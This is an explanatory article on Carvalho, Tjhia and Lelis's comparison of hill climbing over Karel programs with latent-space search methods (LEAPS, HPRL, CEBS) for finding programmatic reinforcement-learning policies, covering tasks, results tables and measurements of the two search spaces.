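# Levi Lelis on programmatic versus latent spaces for searching policies

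## Programs as policies and the case for a learned search space

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns to collect more reward by adjusting its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Most researchers represent the policy as a neural network, whose numerical weights mean little to a human reader. A programmatic policy is instead written as a program in a small, human-readable language, and learning one means finding a good program among those the language allows.

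Levi Lelis is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a fellow of Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. According to his Amii profile, *Levi Lelis*, his group works on algorithms that generate knowledge people can easily interpret, such as strategies for games. He wrote *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) with Tales Carvalho, whose master's thesis he supervised, and Kenneth Tjhia, another member of the group. They asked whether a good program is easier to find in the space of programs itself or in a learned space of vectors, each of which a neural network decodes into a program. The designers of two earlier systems, LEAPS and HPRL, had favoured the learned space.

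### Karel: a robot, its language and its memory

All three research teams worked with Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around walls and picks up or puts down markers. Richard Pattis designed the original Karel language to teach programming to beginners. Researchers still use it to compare methods, as in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026). The teams' version is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, with a short grammar. The robot's five actions are `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`, and its five perceptions are `frontIsClear`, `leftIsClear`, `rightIsClear`, `markersPresent` and `noMarkersPresent`. A program combines them using `while` loops, `repeat` loops with a fixed count of up to 19, and conditionals with or without an `else` branch. The language has no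 variables or subroutines.

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the language with this program:

```
DEF run m(
  IF c( markersPresent c) i(
    pickMarker move
  i)
m)
```

The letters attached to the brackets only mark which kind of block opens and closes. If a marker lies on the robot's cell, the robot picks one up and moves forward; otherwise it does nothing. The same program can also be represented as a syntax tree, whose branches follow the rules of the grammar. The root is the whole program, and below it is the `if` statement, which has two branches. One branch is the condition and ends in the leaf `markersPresent`. The other is a sequence of two statements and ends in the leaves `pickMarker` and `move`. The tree form is useful for search because replacing a branch with another that the grammar allows there always gives a valid program.

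The robot perceives walls only in the cells directly ahead, to the left and to the right, and markers only in its own cell. Since `noMarkersPresent` is the negation of `markersPresent`, the robot can distinguish at most 16 situations, however large the grid. Many positions therefore look identical, and the problem is partially observable because the current observation does not determine the state of the world.

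A program can cope with this because it has a place in its own text. Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Search Spaces for Programmatic Policies in POMDPs*, the master's thesis, gives the example of a loop that repeats "turn left, move, turn right, move" until the robot stands on a marker. Put the robot on a staircase that rises to the right, and each round lifts it one step. Just after it has moved up, the cells around it are clear and there is no marker. Just after it has then turned right, it perceives exactly the same thing. The correct action differs, though: first turn, then move. A rule that assigns one action to each observation has to fail here, while the program simply carries on from the line it has reached. Formally, the policy is a function

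$$\pi: \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{H} \rightarrow \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{H}$$

which takes an observation and an internal state and gives back an action and a new internal state. In Karel the internal state is the pointer to the current line. The environment is deterministic, so a program and a starting grid together fix the whole sequence of actions. They also fix the return, the total reward of one episode, which is at most 1 in the Karel tasks. The aim is to find the program with the highest average return over the possible starting grids.

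### Why programs, and why they are hard to find

Carvalho and colleagues give several reasons for representing policies as programs. One is that the language restricts what a policy can express, which may favour rules that generalize to new situations. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), including Lelis, later questioned the evidence for this claim. Another reason is that programs are made of parts, so a learner can reuse a part that worked elsewhere.

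The case for verification is stronger, though narrower. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees, which are essentially nested if-statements, to play a toy version of the video game Pong. Their verification method first found a counterexample. They removed it by lengthening the paddle slightly, and then proved that the controller never loses. Decision trees have no loops, so the proof covers a simpler kind of program than Karel programs.

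Programmatic policies can be readable enough for people to check and edit. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) found a program that controls a simulated racing car's accelerator using two of the 29 available sensors, which anyone can confirm by reading the program. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, which introduced LEAPS, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked people to repair imperfect Karel programs by hand. Three edits raised the return by 97.1% on average.

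Finding the program is hard. Even without loops or conditions, the grammar allows 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten actions. Neural networks have enormous spaces of weights too, but they are usually trained by gradient descent, which can compute which small adjustments to the weights help as long as the return changes smoothly with them. Programs can't be adjusted gradually in this way. For example, replacing `markersPresent` with `noMarkersPresent` in the program above makes the robot try to pick up markers only where there are none.

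Some languages allow programs to be trained by gradient descent. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) do this by giving each possible program structure a probability and pushing the probabilities towards a single choice. Their language has if-then-else statements over numerical conditions, but no loops. Carvalho and colleagues argue that languages whose policies have internal states require combinatorial search, which tries out candidate programs and compares their returns.

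Local search is the simplest form of this. It starts from some program, makes slightly altered copies, moves to a better one, and repeats. Verma and colleagues considered it in 2018 but advised against it. In their experience, the reward varied too irregularly from one program to the next, and searching on it directly performed poorly. Instead, they trained a neural network first and then looked for a program that imitated it. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a similar procedure that also imitates a trained neural policy.

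The 2018 conclusion may not apply to Karel. Racing programs contain real-valued constants that the search has to tune along with the structure. Karel's conditions are fixed yes-or-no perceptions, and Hu and colleagues note that searching over the structure alone can work well in such domains. Lelis's group had also used local search over programs before, to find strategies for multiplayer games.

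### LEAPS: learn the space first, then search it

Trivedi and colleagues, then at the University of Southern California, took a different approach. They considered it extremely difficult to compose a program by trial and error one token (a word or symbol in the program's text) at a time, so they proposed learning a latent space, a space of vectors in which nearby vectors decode into programs that behave alike. Their method is called LEAPS, short for Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis.

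They first generated 50,000 distinct random programs, without reference to any task, and used 35,000 of them for training. Choosing tokens uniformly would have produced almost nothing but strings of actions, so they set the probabilities by hand. For example, a statement becomes a `while` loop with probability 0.15 and a single action with probability 0.2. The programs average 17.9 tokens, with a maximum of 44. They then ran each program from ten starting points and checked that the runs together covered every branch.

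The method then uses two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The encoder turns a program into a vector of 256 numbers, and the decoder turns a vector back into a program, with a filter that blocks any token the grammar forbids. Training minimizes three quantities, called losses, that shape the space of these vectors.

The program reconstruction loss penalizes the decoder when it fails to reproduce the text of the original program, and it keeps the vectors close to a standard distribution. On its own, it groups programs with similar text, which doesn't quite suit a search because programs with different text, such as `repeat` twice `move` and `move move`, can have the same effect.

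The program behaviour reconstruction loss compares what the two programs do. Write $\rho$ for the original program, $\hat\rho$ for the decoded one, and $\text{EXEC}_i$ for the action a program takes at step $i$. The matching score is

$$R_{\text{mat}}(\hat\rho,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{EXEC}_i(\hat\rho)=\text{EXEC}_i(\rho)\ \text{for all } i=1,\dots,t\}\right]$$

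where $N$ is the length of the longer action sequence, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over starting grids. In words, it is the share of the episode that passes before the two programs first diverge. If one robot moves, moves, turns left and moves, and the other moves, moves, turns right and moves, the score is 2/4; the agreement at the fourth step no longer counts. Running a program is not a differentiable operation, so Trivedi and colleagues had to train on this score with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the score itself.

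The latent behaviour reconstruction loss avoids that problem. A third network receives the vector and the current state of the grid and predicts the program's next action. Ordinary gradient descent uses its errors to update the encoder, which forces the vector to carry information about the program's behaviour. The third network is used only during training.

These last two, the behaviour losses, are meant to put programs with similar action sequences near each other. Trivedi and colleagues tested this by comparing the behaviour of programs close together in the space. On programs held out of training, the average matching score was 0.22 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.27 with all three losses. The space became smoother, but neighbouring programs still behaved differently for most of an episode.

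Once the space is learned, LEAPS searches it with the cross-entropy method to find a program for a task. It samples a batch of vectors, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and shifts the sampling towards the vectors that earned the highest returns. LEAPS uses the same space for every task without retraining.

### HPRL: chain several programs together

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, accepted the idea of a latent space but found two faults in how LEAPS used it. First, LEAPS can only produce programs like those in its training data. In their tests, it scored 0.59 out of 1 at reproducing target programs of 25 actions and 0.13 at reproducing programs of 100 actions. Second, LEAPS judges a candidate only by the return of the whole program, so when one half is good and the other is bad, the search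 cannot tell which half to keep.

Their system, HPRL, starts from a million programs, filtered to remove pointless ones such as those that turn left and immediately right. They dropped the program behaviour reconstruction loss, which had brought no significant gain and made training slow and unstable. They also added layers that compress the vector from 256 numbers to 64, because the next stage has to choose vectors, which is easier with fewer numbers to set.

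That next stage is a meta-policy, a neural network whose actions are whole programs. Given the state of the grid, it outputs a vector that the decoder turns into a program. The robot runs the program until it ends or reaches 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward earned during the run, takes in the new state and picks the next program. After a fixed number of rounds, the programs are joined end to end to form the solution. Each program now earns its own reward, and the combined solution can be longer than any program in the training data. On the 100-action targets, HPRL scored 0.26, which is double LEAPS's score but still low.

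### The missing baseline

Both systems rest on the premise that the latent space is easier to search than the space of programs. Trivedi and colleagues tested their two-stage design against a method without a latent space, which they called "Naïve". One test was to reproduce the behaviour of four given programs, scored by the matching formula plus a bonus of 0.1 for correct syntax.

| Method | Source of candidate programs | How it improves them | Average score (maximum 1.1) |
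|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | Network that writes tokens directly | Trains the network on reward | 0.56 |
| LEAPS, random sampling | Latent space | Keeps the best of 64 random vectors | 0.58 |
| LEAPS, text loss only | Latent space | Cross-entropy search | 0.67 |
| LEAPS, all three losses | Latent space | Cross-entropy search | 0.84 |

Naïve fell furthest behind LEAPS, proportionally, on the most complex target, which had one loop and three conditionals. Naïve scored 0.16 there and LEAPS scored 0.57. Naïve also scored below LEAPS on all six Karel tasks, with returns between 0.07 and 0.76. Trivedi and colleagues took this as evidence that synthesizing programs from scratch using only rewards is hard and inefficient.

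Naïve's results are evidence about one way of searching for programs without a learned space. Naïve is a recurrent network that writes a program token by token, with only the previous token as input at each step. Trivedi and colleagues trained it for two million steps in Karel with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then had it write 64 programs and kept the best. It never changes one part of a promising program to see whether the return goes up. Its typical failure also looks specific to the method. It rarely wrote loops or conditionals and instead produced long strings of actions, which Trivedi and colleagues thought was probably because actions bring reward sooner.

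The table includes search with a latent space, a latent space with hardly any search, and a trained generator with neither, but no search without a latent space. This omission matters because the random-sampling row suggests that much of the advantage came from searching. Without search, the full latent space did about as well as Naïve, and on four of the six Karel tasks it did worse. Liu and colleagues likewise compared HPRL with neural policies, decision trees, LEAPS and random samples from the latent space, but not with a search over programs themselves.

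Carvalho and colleagues set out to provide that baseline. They hypothesized that finding good policies is *not easier* in the latent space than in the programmatic space, at least for the tasks and latent spaces of the earlier work. They argued that the latent space has the same two problems it was supposed to solve. It is high-dimensional, and its return is not differentiable, because the only way to evaluate a vector is to decode it and run the program. A small change to a vector either decodes into the same program, leaving the return unchanged, or into a different one, in which case the return may jump. This is why LEAPS has to search without gradients.

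The argument does not prove the hypothesis. A latent space could still work better if it held fewer programs to try, or if better programs tended to lie next to good ones, as the behaviour losses are meant to ensure. Neither team had tested whether these advantages are large enough to justify the effort of learning the space.

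## Hill climbing against latent-space search on ten Karel tasks

A local search can only move to candidates close to its current one, so its success depends on what counts as close. The neighbourhood function determines this by producing the candidates. Carvalho and colleagues compared a neighbourhood function that edits a program directly with one that shifts a vector in the latent space that Trivedi and colleagues had trained for LEAPS.

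### Neighbours in the two spaces

To make a neighbour in the programmatic space, the search picks a random node of the program's syntax tree and deletes one of the branches below it. It then generates a replacement by drawing grammar rules with fixed probabilities until the code is complete. A missing statement becomes a sequence of two statements with probability 0.5, a single action with 0.2, a `while` loop with 0.15, an `if` with 0.08, an `if` with an `else` branch with 0.04, and a `repeat` loop with 0.03.

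Take the earlier program that picks up a marker and moves. Suppose the search draws the `if` node and deletes its body. With the lettered brackets left out, the three stages look like this:

```
if markersPresent: pickMarker, move
if markersPresent: ?
if markersPresent: while frontIsClear: move
```

Filling the gap this way takes five draws: a `while` loop (0.15), a condition without `not` (0.9), `frontIsClear` (0.5), a single action as the loop's body (0.2) and `move` (0.5). The product is about 0.007, so this body would turn up roughly once in 150 attempts. The original program picks up a marker and takes one step, while its neighbour leaves the marker where it is and moves the robot to the next wall. Other mutations can change as little as a single action or, if the search draws the root, replace the whole program.

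The search discards any neighbour that exceeds a size limit and draws again. A program may have a syntax tree of height at most 4, use the sequencing rule at most six times, and contain at most 45 symbols in its text. These limits, like the probabilities, come from the procedure that generated LEAPS's training programs.

In the latent space, a neighbour of the vector $z$ is the program

$$\rho' = P(z+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma I_d)$$

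where $P$ is the decoder, $d$ is the number of entries in the vector (256 here) and $\epsilon$ is random noise added to every entry. A larger $\sigma$ means larger steps. No syntax tree is involved, and the decoder may rewrite any part of the program. Carvalho specifies in the thesis that programs decoded in this way face no size check.

### Three search algorithms

Hill climbing (HC) starts from a random program sampled using the grammar's probabilities. It runs the program on 16 starting grids and averages the returns. It then generates 250 neighbours, evaluates each in the same way and moves to the best one if it improves on the current program. If none of them does, the climb ends, and HC restarts from a new random program if any budget remains.

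HC accepts a neighbour only if its return is higher than the current program's, so it cannot move across a plateau of equal returns. Once it reaches a local maximum, a candidate better than all its sampled neighbours but not the best overall, it can only find a better program by restarting.

The cross-entropy method, which LEAPS uses, averages the best vectors of each batch and samples the next batch around the average. This can lose good programs, because if two successful vectors lie far apart, the point halfway between them may decode into a program that resembles neither.

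Carvalho and colleagues therefore added a latent search of their own, cross-entropy beam search (CEBS), which skips the averaging. It generates 64 neighbours and keeps the best 16, called the beam. It then generates four neighbours of each, giving 64 candidates again, and repeats the process until the beam's average return stops rising. Because CEBS follows several promising vectors separately, one can lead to a good policy even if the others fail.

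### The tasks

Trivedi and colleagues designed the first six tasks below, and Liu and colleagues added the last four as a harder set. The descriptions follow Carvalho and colleagues.

| Task | Grid | What the robot has to do | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 12×12 | Reach a marker on a staircase | 1 for success, −1 for leaving the stairs |
| Maze | 8×8 | Reach a marker in a random maze | 1 for success |
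| TopOff | 12×12 | Add a marker to each one on the bottom row | Share of markers topped |
| FourCorners | 12×12 | Put a marker in each corner | Share of corners |
| Harvester | 8×8 | Pick up a marker from every cell | Share of markers |
| CleanHouse | 14×22 | Pick up ten markers along the walls of a many-roomed house | Share of markers |
| DoorKey | 8×8 | Pick up a key, then reach a goal in a second room | 0.5 for each stage |
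| OneStroke | 8×8 | Visit every cell once; visited cells become walls, and touching one ends the episode | Share of cells |
| Seeder | 8×8 | Put one marker in every cell | Share of cells |
| Snake | 8×8 | Reach 20 markers in turn without hitting a body that grows with each | Share of the 20 |

Each episode of StairClimber and Maze either succeeds or fails, but scores are averaged over 16 grids, so hill climbing can still improve a program gradually. For example, a program that solves five of the mazes scores higher than one that solves four.

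DoorKey is harder for hill climbing. A wall splits the grid into two rooms. The robot starts at a random position in the left room, which contains a marker that serves as the key. Picking up this marker earns 0.5 and opens a door in the wall. The robot must then enter the right room, find a second marker and, in Liu and colleagues' version, put another marker on top of it. This earns the remaining 0.5, with no reward for the steps in between.

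A program that always fetches the key but does nothing else scores 0.5. Adding half of the second stage doesn't raise the return, so HC rejects the change. HC has to add a working second stage in one mutation, or start from a program that already contains most of one. For example, a loop that turns right and moves until the robot stands on a marker, followed by `putMarker`, works as the second stage on some grids. Sampling from the grammar produces exactly this code about once in five million draws, although many other second stages would also work.

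### The results

Each run of HC and CEBS could use up to one million program evaluations, including restarts. That allows about 4,000 rounds of HC at 250 neighbours a round. Carvalho and colleagues repeated each search 32 times with different random seeds. They took the scores of LEAPS and HPRL from published results. The table gives the average return and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. Errors that round to zero are not shown.

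| Task | HC (programmatic) | CEBS (latent) | HPRL (latent) | LEAPS (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 ± 0.07 |
| FourCorners | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 ± 0.25 |
| Harvester | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 ± 0.02 |
| CleanHouse | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| DoorKey | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
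| OneStroke | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.14 |
| Seeder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| Snake | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.06 |

HC matches or beats every latent method on every task. HPRL and CEBS also score 1.00 on the six easier tasks, so HC's lead over them comes entirely from the four hard tasks, where it beats HPRL by 0.15 to 0.42. On Snake, HC's average score corresponds to 13 of 20 markers, compared with fewer than seven for HPRL.

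HC did this with programs of at most 45 symbols, while HPRL can join up to five programs of 40 tokens each. On these four tasks, being allowed longer programs did not make up for the difference in search.

On DoorKey, one of HC's programs achieved the full return of 1. It sends the robot to a wall, turns it left and moves it one cell. It then repeats "turn right, move, move" until the robot stands on the key. If the cell to the left is clear, the robot picks up the key, takes two steps and starts a slightly different loop, which ends at the goal, where the robot puts down a marker.

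Carvalho and colleagues took the average of 0.84 as a sign that HC can sometimes escape the local maximum at 0.5. They conjectured that the programmatic space makes this possible, because HC has no escape mechanism of its own. Restarts also matter, because few climbs get past 0.5, but each of the 32 runs could make many attempts and keep the best result.

### Search space or search algorithm?

The table compares combinations of a space and an algorithm, so a higher score for HC could come from either. CEBS helps separate the two because it searches the latent space trained for LEAPS with a different algorithm. On Seeder, changing the algorithm alone raises the return from 0.51 to 1.00, which closes the gap between LEAPS and HC. It closes 0.25 of the 0.30 gap on OneStroke, but only 0.03 of the 0.42 gap on Snake and none of the gap on DoorKey.

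Much of LEAPS's deficit therefore came from its search algorithm. CEBS had a different budget from the published LEAPS runs, but this probably explains little of the improvement. When Carvalho and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method themselves, their results differed from the published ones in only a few cases, and only slightly.

The program CEBS found for Seeder shows how much LEAPS's search had missed:

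```
while noMarkersPresent:
    putMarker
    move
    move
    while markersPresent:
        turnRight
        move
```

To solve Seeder, the robot puts down a marker, moves two cells and, if it finds a marker there, circles until it reaches an empty cell. This program needs only two loops and five actions, and LEAPS's latent space already contained it. Liu and colleagues, however, had attributed LEAPS's difficulty with Seeder, OneStroke and Snake to the complexity of the tasks, which HPRL was meant to handle by composing several programs. CEBS also beats HPRL on OneStroke without training a meta-policy.

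The case for the programmatic space is strongest on DoorKey and Snake, where HC is far ahead of both CEBS and HPRL. Carvalho and colleagues write that on DoorKey, LEAPS, HPRL and CEBS could find only policies with a return of 0.5, but their appendix lists a CEBS program that scores 0.6875. A program could earn this score by fetching the key on all 16 grids and reaching the goal on six of them. If one of the 32 CEBS runs had ended with this program and the others at 0.5, the average would have rounded to 0.51, so the program may come from a separate run. Latent search can evidently exceed 0.5 on DoorKey, though it seems to do so rarely.

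Carvalho and colleagues also tested whether different starting points explained the gap. HC normally starts from programs drawn from the grammar, and the two latent searches start from random vectors. For the test, they started HC from decoded random vectors and the latent searches from programs drawn from the grammar. Most results hardly changed, and a few were slightly worse. HC's advantage must therefore arise after the first candidate, from the neighbours it evaluates or how it selects among them.

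HC needs no training, but it does rely on prior knowledge, because it writes its first program and fills every gap using the probabilities taken from LEAPS. The latent space also depends on these probabilities through its training data, so they do not obviously favour HC. Carvalho and colleagues report no test with other probabilities, so it is unclear how well HC would do in a new language for which nobody had chosen sensible values.

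### How comparable are the published scores?

Carvalho and colleagues ran HC and CEBS under the same conditions, but the LEAPS and HPRL scores come from experiments that were set up differently. Liu and colleagues used three random seeds, trained HPRL's meta-policy for 25 million steps, and evaluated programs on ten random grids, so the budget of one million evaluations does not apply to HPRL.

The LEAPS column also seems to mix scores from two versions of LEAPS. The scores for CleanHouse and Harvester, 0.32 and 0.70, match those of a version that Liu and colleagues retrained on a larger set of programs. Trivedi and colleagues had originally reported 0.18 and 0.45. For FourCorners, the table uses the original score of 0.45, although the retrained version reached 0.75. The ranking is the same with either version, because HC scores 1.00 on all three tasks.

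The rules may differ slightly too. Liu and colleagues give no reward on FourCorners if any marker lands in the wrong place, and they end a Seeder episode when the robot puts a second marker in a cell. Carvalho and colleagues mention neither rule. On FourCorners, a difference could affect only the comparison with LEAPS, since HPRL already has a perfect score. On Seeder, the programs Carvalho and colleagues list for HC and CEBS put markers only in empty cells, so the stricter rule would not have ended their episodes.

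HC and CEBS also appear to receive their final scores on the same 16 grids that guided the search. Among a million candidates, some will suit those grids by luck and do worse on others. This affects HC and CEBS alike, but Trivedi and colleagues drew a new random grid for every episode, so the comparison with LEAPS may favour HC a little. Such luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on Snake.

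### Stricter rules and running time

Carvalho and colleagues also tried all ten tasks in a version they call Crashable, in which any invalid action, such as walking into a wall, ends the episode. In the ordinary version the episode can continue after such actions, but here a program has to check for them first. They ran HC, CEBS and the cross-entropy method 16 times each, and the gap between HC and the latent searches was wider than in the ordinary version.

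Their explanation is that LEAPS learned its latent space from programs running under the ordinary rules, so what it learned about behaviour may not carry over. This is plausible, since two programs can behave alike until one hits a wall and the episode ends. But they did not test this by retraining the latent space under the new rules. HC's lead was already largest on some of the hardest tasks, so the added difficulty alone might also have widened it. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for someone who wants to reuse a trained latent space when the rules change.

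HC also generates candidates faster. Generating one neighbour took 0.0021 seconds on average in the programmatic space and 0.0293 seconds in the latent space, where a neural network has to decode each program. A million neighbours would therefore take about 35 minutes in the programmatic space and eight hours in the latent space, not counting the time to run the programs in Karel. Decoding many vectors in parallel could narrow the difference. The return table counts programs evaluated, so it doesn't reflect this speed or the training that HC avoids.

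## Measurements of the two spaces

Carvalho and colleagues measured the two spaces directly because the scores on the ten tasks do not show why searching over programs worked better. They examined how similarly neighbouring programs behave in each space, and how often a single climb from a random start ends at a good program. For the latent space, they used the one that Trivedi and colleagues had trained for LEAPS.

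### Behaviour similarity and the identity rate

If the behaviour losses make the latent space easier to search, neighbouring programs in it should behave more alike than those in the programmatic space, which involves no training. To test this, Carvalho and colleagues took pairs of programs that start from the same grid $s_0$ and applied the matching score from LEAPS's training. The score is the number of consecutive actions, counted from the start, that the two action sequences share, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

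Suppose one program makes the robot move, move, turn left and move, and another makes it move, move, put down a marker, turn left and move. The sequences have four and five actions and agree on the first two, so their similarity is 2/5.

The behaviour similarity of a whole space is an average over random walks. A walk starts at a random program $\rho_0$, moves to one random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that, and so on for $n$ steps, ending at $\rho_n$:

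$$\text{behaviour similarity}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{similarity}(\rho_0,\rho_n,s_0)\right]$$

A high value can be misleading, because a slightly shifted vector may decode into exactly the same program. That neighbour has a perfect similarity of 1, but it is useless to a search that has already evaluated the program. Carvalho and colleagues therefore also report the identity rate, the share of walks that end on the program they started from:

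$$\text{identity rate}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\rho_n=\rho_0\}\right]$$

Two spaces could both have a behaviour similarity of 0.8 after one step but differ in how many neighbours are identical to the original. If 60% are identical in the first space, the other 40% have an average similarity of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5. If only 20% are identical in the second, the rest average 0.75. A step in the second space is then twice as likely to produce a new program, and the new programs behave more like the original on average.

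The identity rate misses neighbours that differ in text but not in behaviour. For example, the condition of an `if markersPresent` at the start of a `while noMarkersPresent` loop can never be true, so changing the body of the `if` has no effect. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis (2024) found that such neighbours are common in the programmatic space of MicroRTS, a strategy game, and described two problems they cause. The search evaluates the same behaviour repeatedly. And if all the neighbours it samples behave like the current program, it has to restart, even when a much better program is close by.

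For the Karel measurements, Carvalho and colleagues drew 1,000 starting programs from each space and ran them on 32 random grids unrelated to the ten tasks. The walks had one to ten steps. They repeated the latent-space walks with noise levels $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, which LEAPS and HPRL commonly use. A random starting vector of 256 numbers has a length of about 16, and the length of one step at these noise levels is about 1.6, 4 or 8.

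The programmatic space, which requires no training, had a behaviour similarity comparable to that of the latent space. The latent space reached high similarity at the lowest noise level, but its identity rate was also higher there, so some of the similarity came from neighbours that had not changed.

Editing a program preserves some of its behaviour, because after a mutation the robot acts exactly as before until it reaches the new code. Training a network to place similar programs together may therefore add little to what the syntax already provides.

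Carvalho and colleagues conclude that optimizing the behaviour loss alone does not necessarily produce a space that is easy to search. The two spaces scored about the same on behaviour similarity but led to very different search results. One likely reason is that shared opening actions predict return poorly. For example, suppose one DoorKey program fetches the key in 10 actions and stops, and another does the same and then reaches the goal in 30 more. Their similarity is only 0.25, although the second program is the kind of improvement the search is meant to find. Conversely, an extra `turnLeft` at the start of a program can reduce the similarity to zero without changing the return.

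### The convergence rate

Since behaviour similarity did not explain the gap, Carvalho and colleagues turned to the returns themselves. They ran the same algorithm, HC, in both spaces and counted how often it succeeded. HC has no way of leaving a local maximum, so its failures reveal how often a space traps a search. In the thesis, Carvalho defines the convergence rate as

$$\text{convergence rate}(N_K,g_{\text{target}})=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0\sim P_0}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\rho^*)\geq g_{\text{target}}\}\right]$$

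where $N_K$ is the neighbourhood function that produces $K$ candidates per round, $P_0$ is the distribution of starting programs, $\rho^*$ is the best program found by the climb from $\rho_0$, and $f$ is its average return. If 7 of 10,000 climbs reach a return of at least 0.9, the convergence rate for that target is 0.0007. Each climb counts once, with no restarts.

Carvalho and colleagues used 32 starting grids for each task. In the latent space, they used the noise level from the original LEAPS experiments, which was 0.5 for FourCorners and Harvester, 0.1 for Maze and 0.25 for the other tasks. They also repeated the test with other neighbourhood sizes, and with other algorithms in the latent space.

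| Space | Algorithm | Neighbours per round | Starts per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | HC | 250 | 10,000 | Programmatic space never worse, often much better |
| Both | HC | 10 and 1,000 | 250 | Programmatic space better at both sizes |
| Latent only | HC, cross-entropy method, CEBS | 64 | 1,000 | CEBS best on Harvester, DoorKey, OneStroke and Seeder |

On the six easier tasks and Seeder, HC and CEBS both ended with a perfect average because each run could restart until it found a solution. In the main test, which looked at single climbs, the programmatic space was more likely than the latent space to lead to high returns, even on tasks where the final scores were equal or nearly equal.

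On DoorKey and Snake, returns above 0.5 are rare even in the programmatic space. Carvalho and colleagues had to magnify that part of their plots to a scale of about one climb in a thousand. In the latent space, none of the 10,000 climbs on DoorKey got above 0.5. By the usual statistical rule, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

HC can average 0.84 on DoorKey despite such small rates because it restarts. If each climb succeeds with probability $p$, $m$ independent climbs produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p=0.001$ and $m=1{,}000$, this is 63%. A budget of one million evaluations covers 1,000 climbs if each takes four rounds of 250 neighbours. Rare successes can therefore largely determine the final score, and with the same budget HC will score much lower in a space where they are several times rarer.

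### Changing the neighbourhood size

Whether HC treats a program as a local maximum depends on $K$, the number of neighbours it samples in each round. If a share $q$ of all possible neighbours are better than the current program, a round finds none of them with probability $(1-q)^K$. When 1% of neighbours are better, HC stops 90% of the time with 10 samples, 8% with 250, and almost never with 1,000.

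Carvalho and colleagues interpret success with 10 neighbours as a sign that a space is robust, since the search needs few samples. They interpret success with 1,000 as a sign of the space's potential in a wider search. The programmatic space did better with both numbers, so its advantage does not depend on the choice of 250 neighbours.

However, these two tests used only 250 starts per task. If one climb in a thousand succeeds, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing no successes. The tests therefore provide useful evidence about common outcomes but little about the rare high returns on DoorKey and Snake.

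The convergence rate also doesn't account for the number of evaluations. A round with 1,000 neighbours uses four times as many evaluations as a round with 250, and a climb that keeps improving uses more than one that stops immediately. The most efficient number of neighbours depends on the task. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) started hill climbing from programs written by a language model and compared fixed sizes of 32, 256 and 2,048. The smallest worked best on CleanHouse and the largest on DoorKey.

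### Are the good programs missing?

Hill climbing (HC) in the latent space could have failed on DoorKey because the space contains no program that scores above 0.5, or because HC didn't reach the ones that do. To find out which, Carvalho and colleagues started a search near a program they already knew to be good.

They chose a program from the programmatic space that scores 0.9375. It finds the key with one loop, picks it up, looks for the goal with a second loop and puts down a marker. They encoded this program as a vector and decoded the vector again. The result scored −0.5. The second loop had disappeared, and so had the `pickMarker` after the first loop, so the robot walked up to the key and then left without it. (The negative score implies a penalty that their description of the task does not mention.)

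They then ran HC in the latent space from that vector, with 1,000 neighbours per round. The search found a program that scores 0.71875 and has both stages again. One loop leads the robot to the key, and after picking it up the robot starts another loop to look for the goal.

Programs that score above 0.5 therefore exist in the latent space, as the CEBS program that scored 0.6875 also shows, but the random starts had no way to reach them. The encoded vector evidently lay in a promising region even though its own program failed, and a search cannot detect such a region in advance. The larger neighbourhood may also have helped, since the 10,000 unsuccessful climbs had only 250 neighbours per round.

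The test does not measure how many good programs the latent space contains. Carvalho and colleagues report one starting program that worked, which is enough to show that it contains at least one. The search did not recover the original 0.9375 program or find another as good. The decoder may be unable to produce some of the best DoorKey programs from any vector, in which case missing programs would be part of the problem.

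### How much the convergence rate explains

Carvalho and colleagues present the convergence rate as an explanation for HC's better scores. The measurement rules out one alternative, that the difference comes from comparing a good algorithm with a bad one, because HC runs in both spaces.

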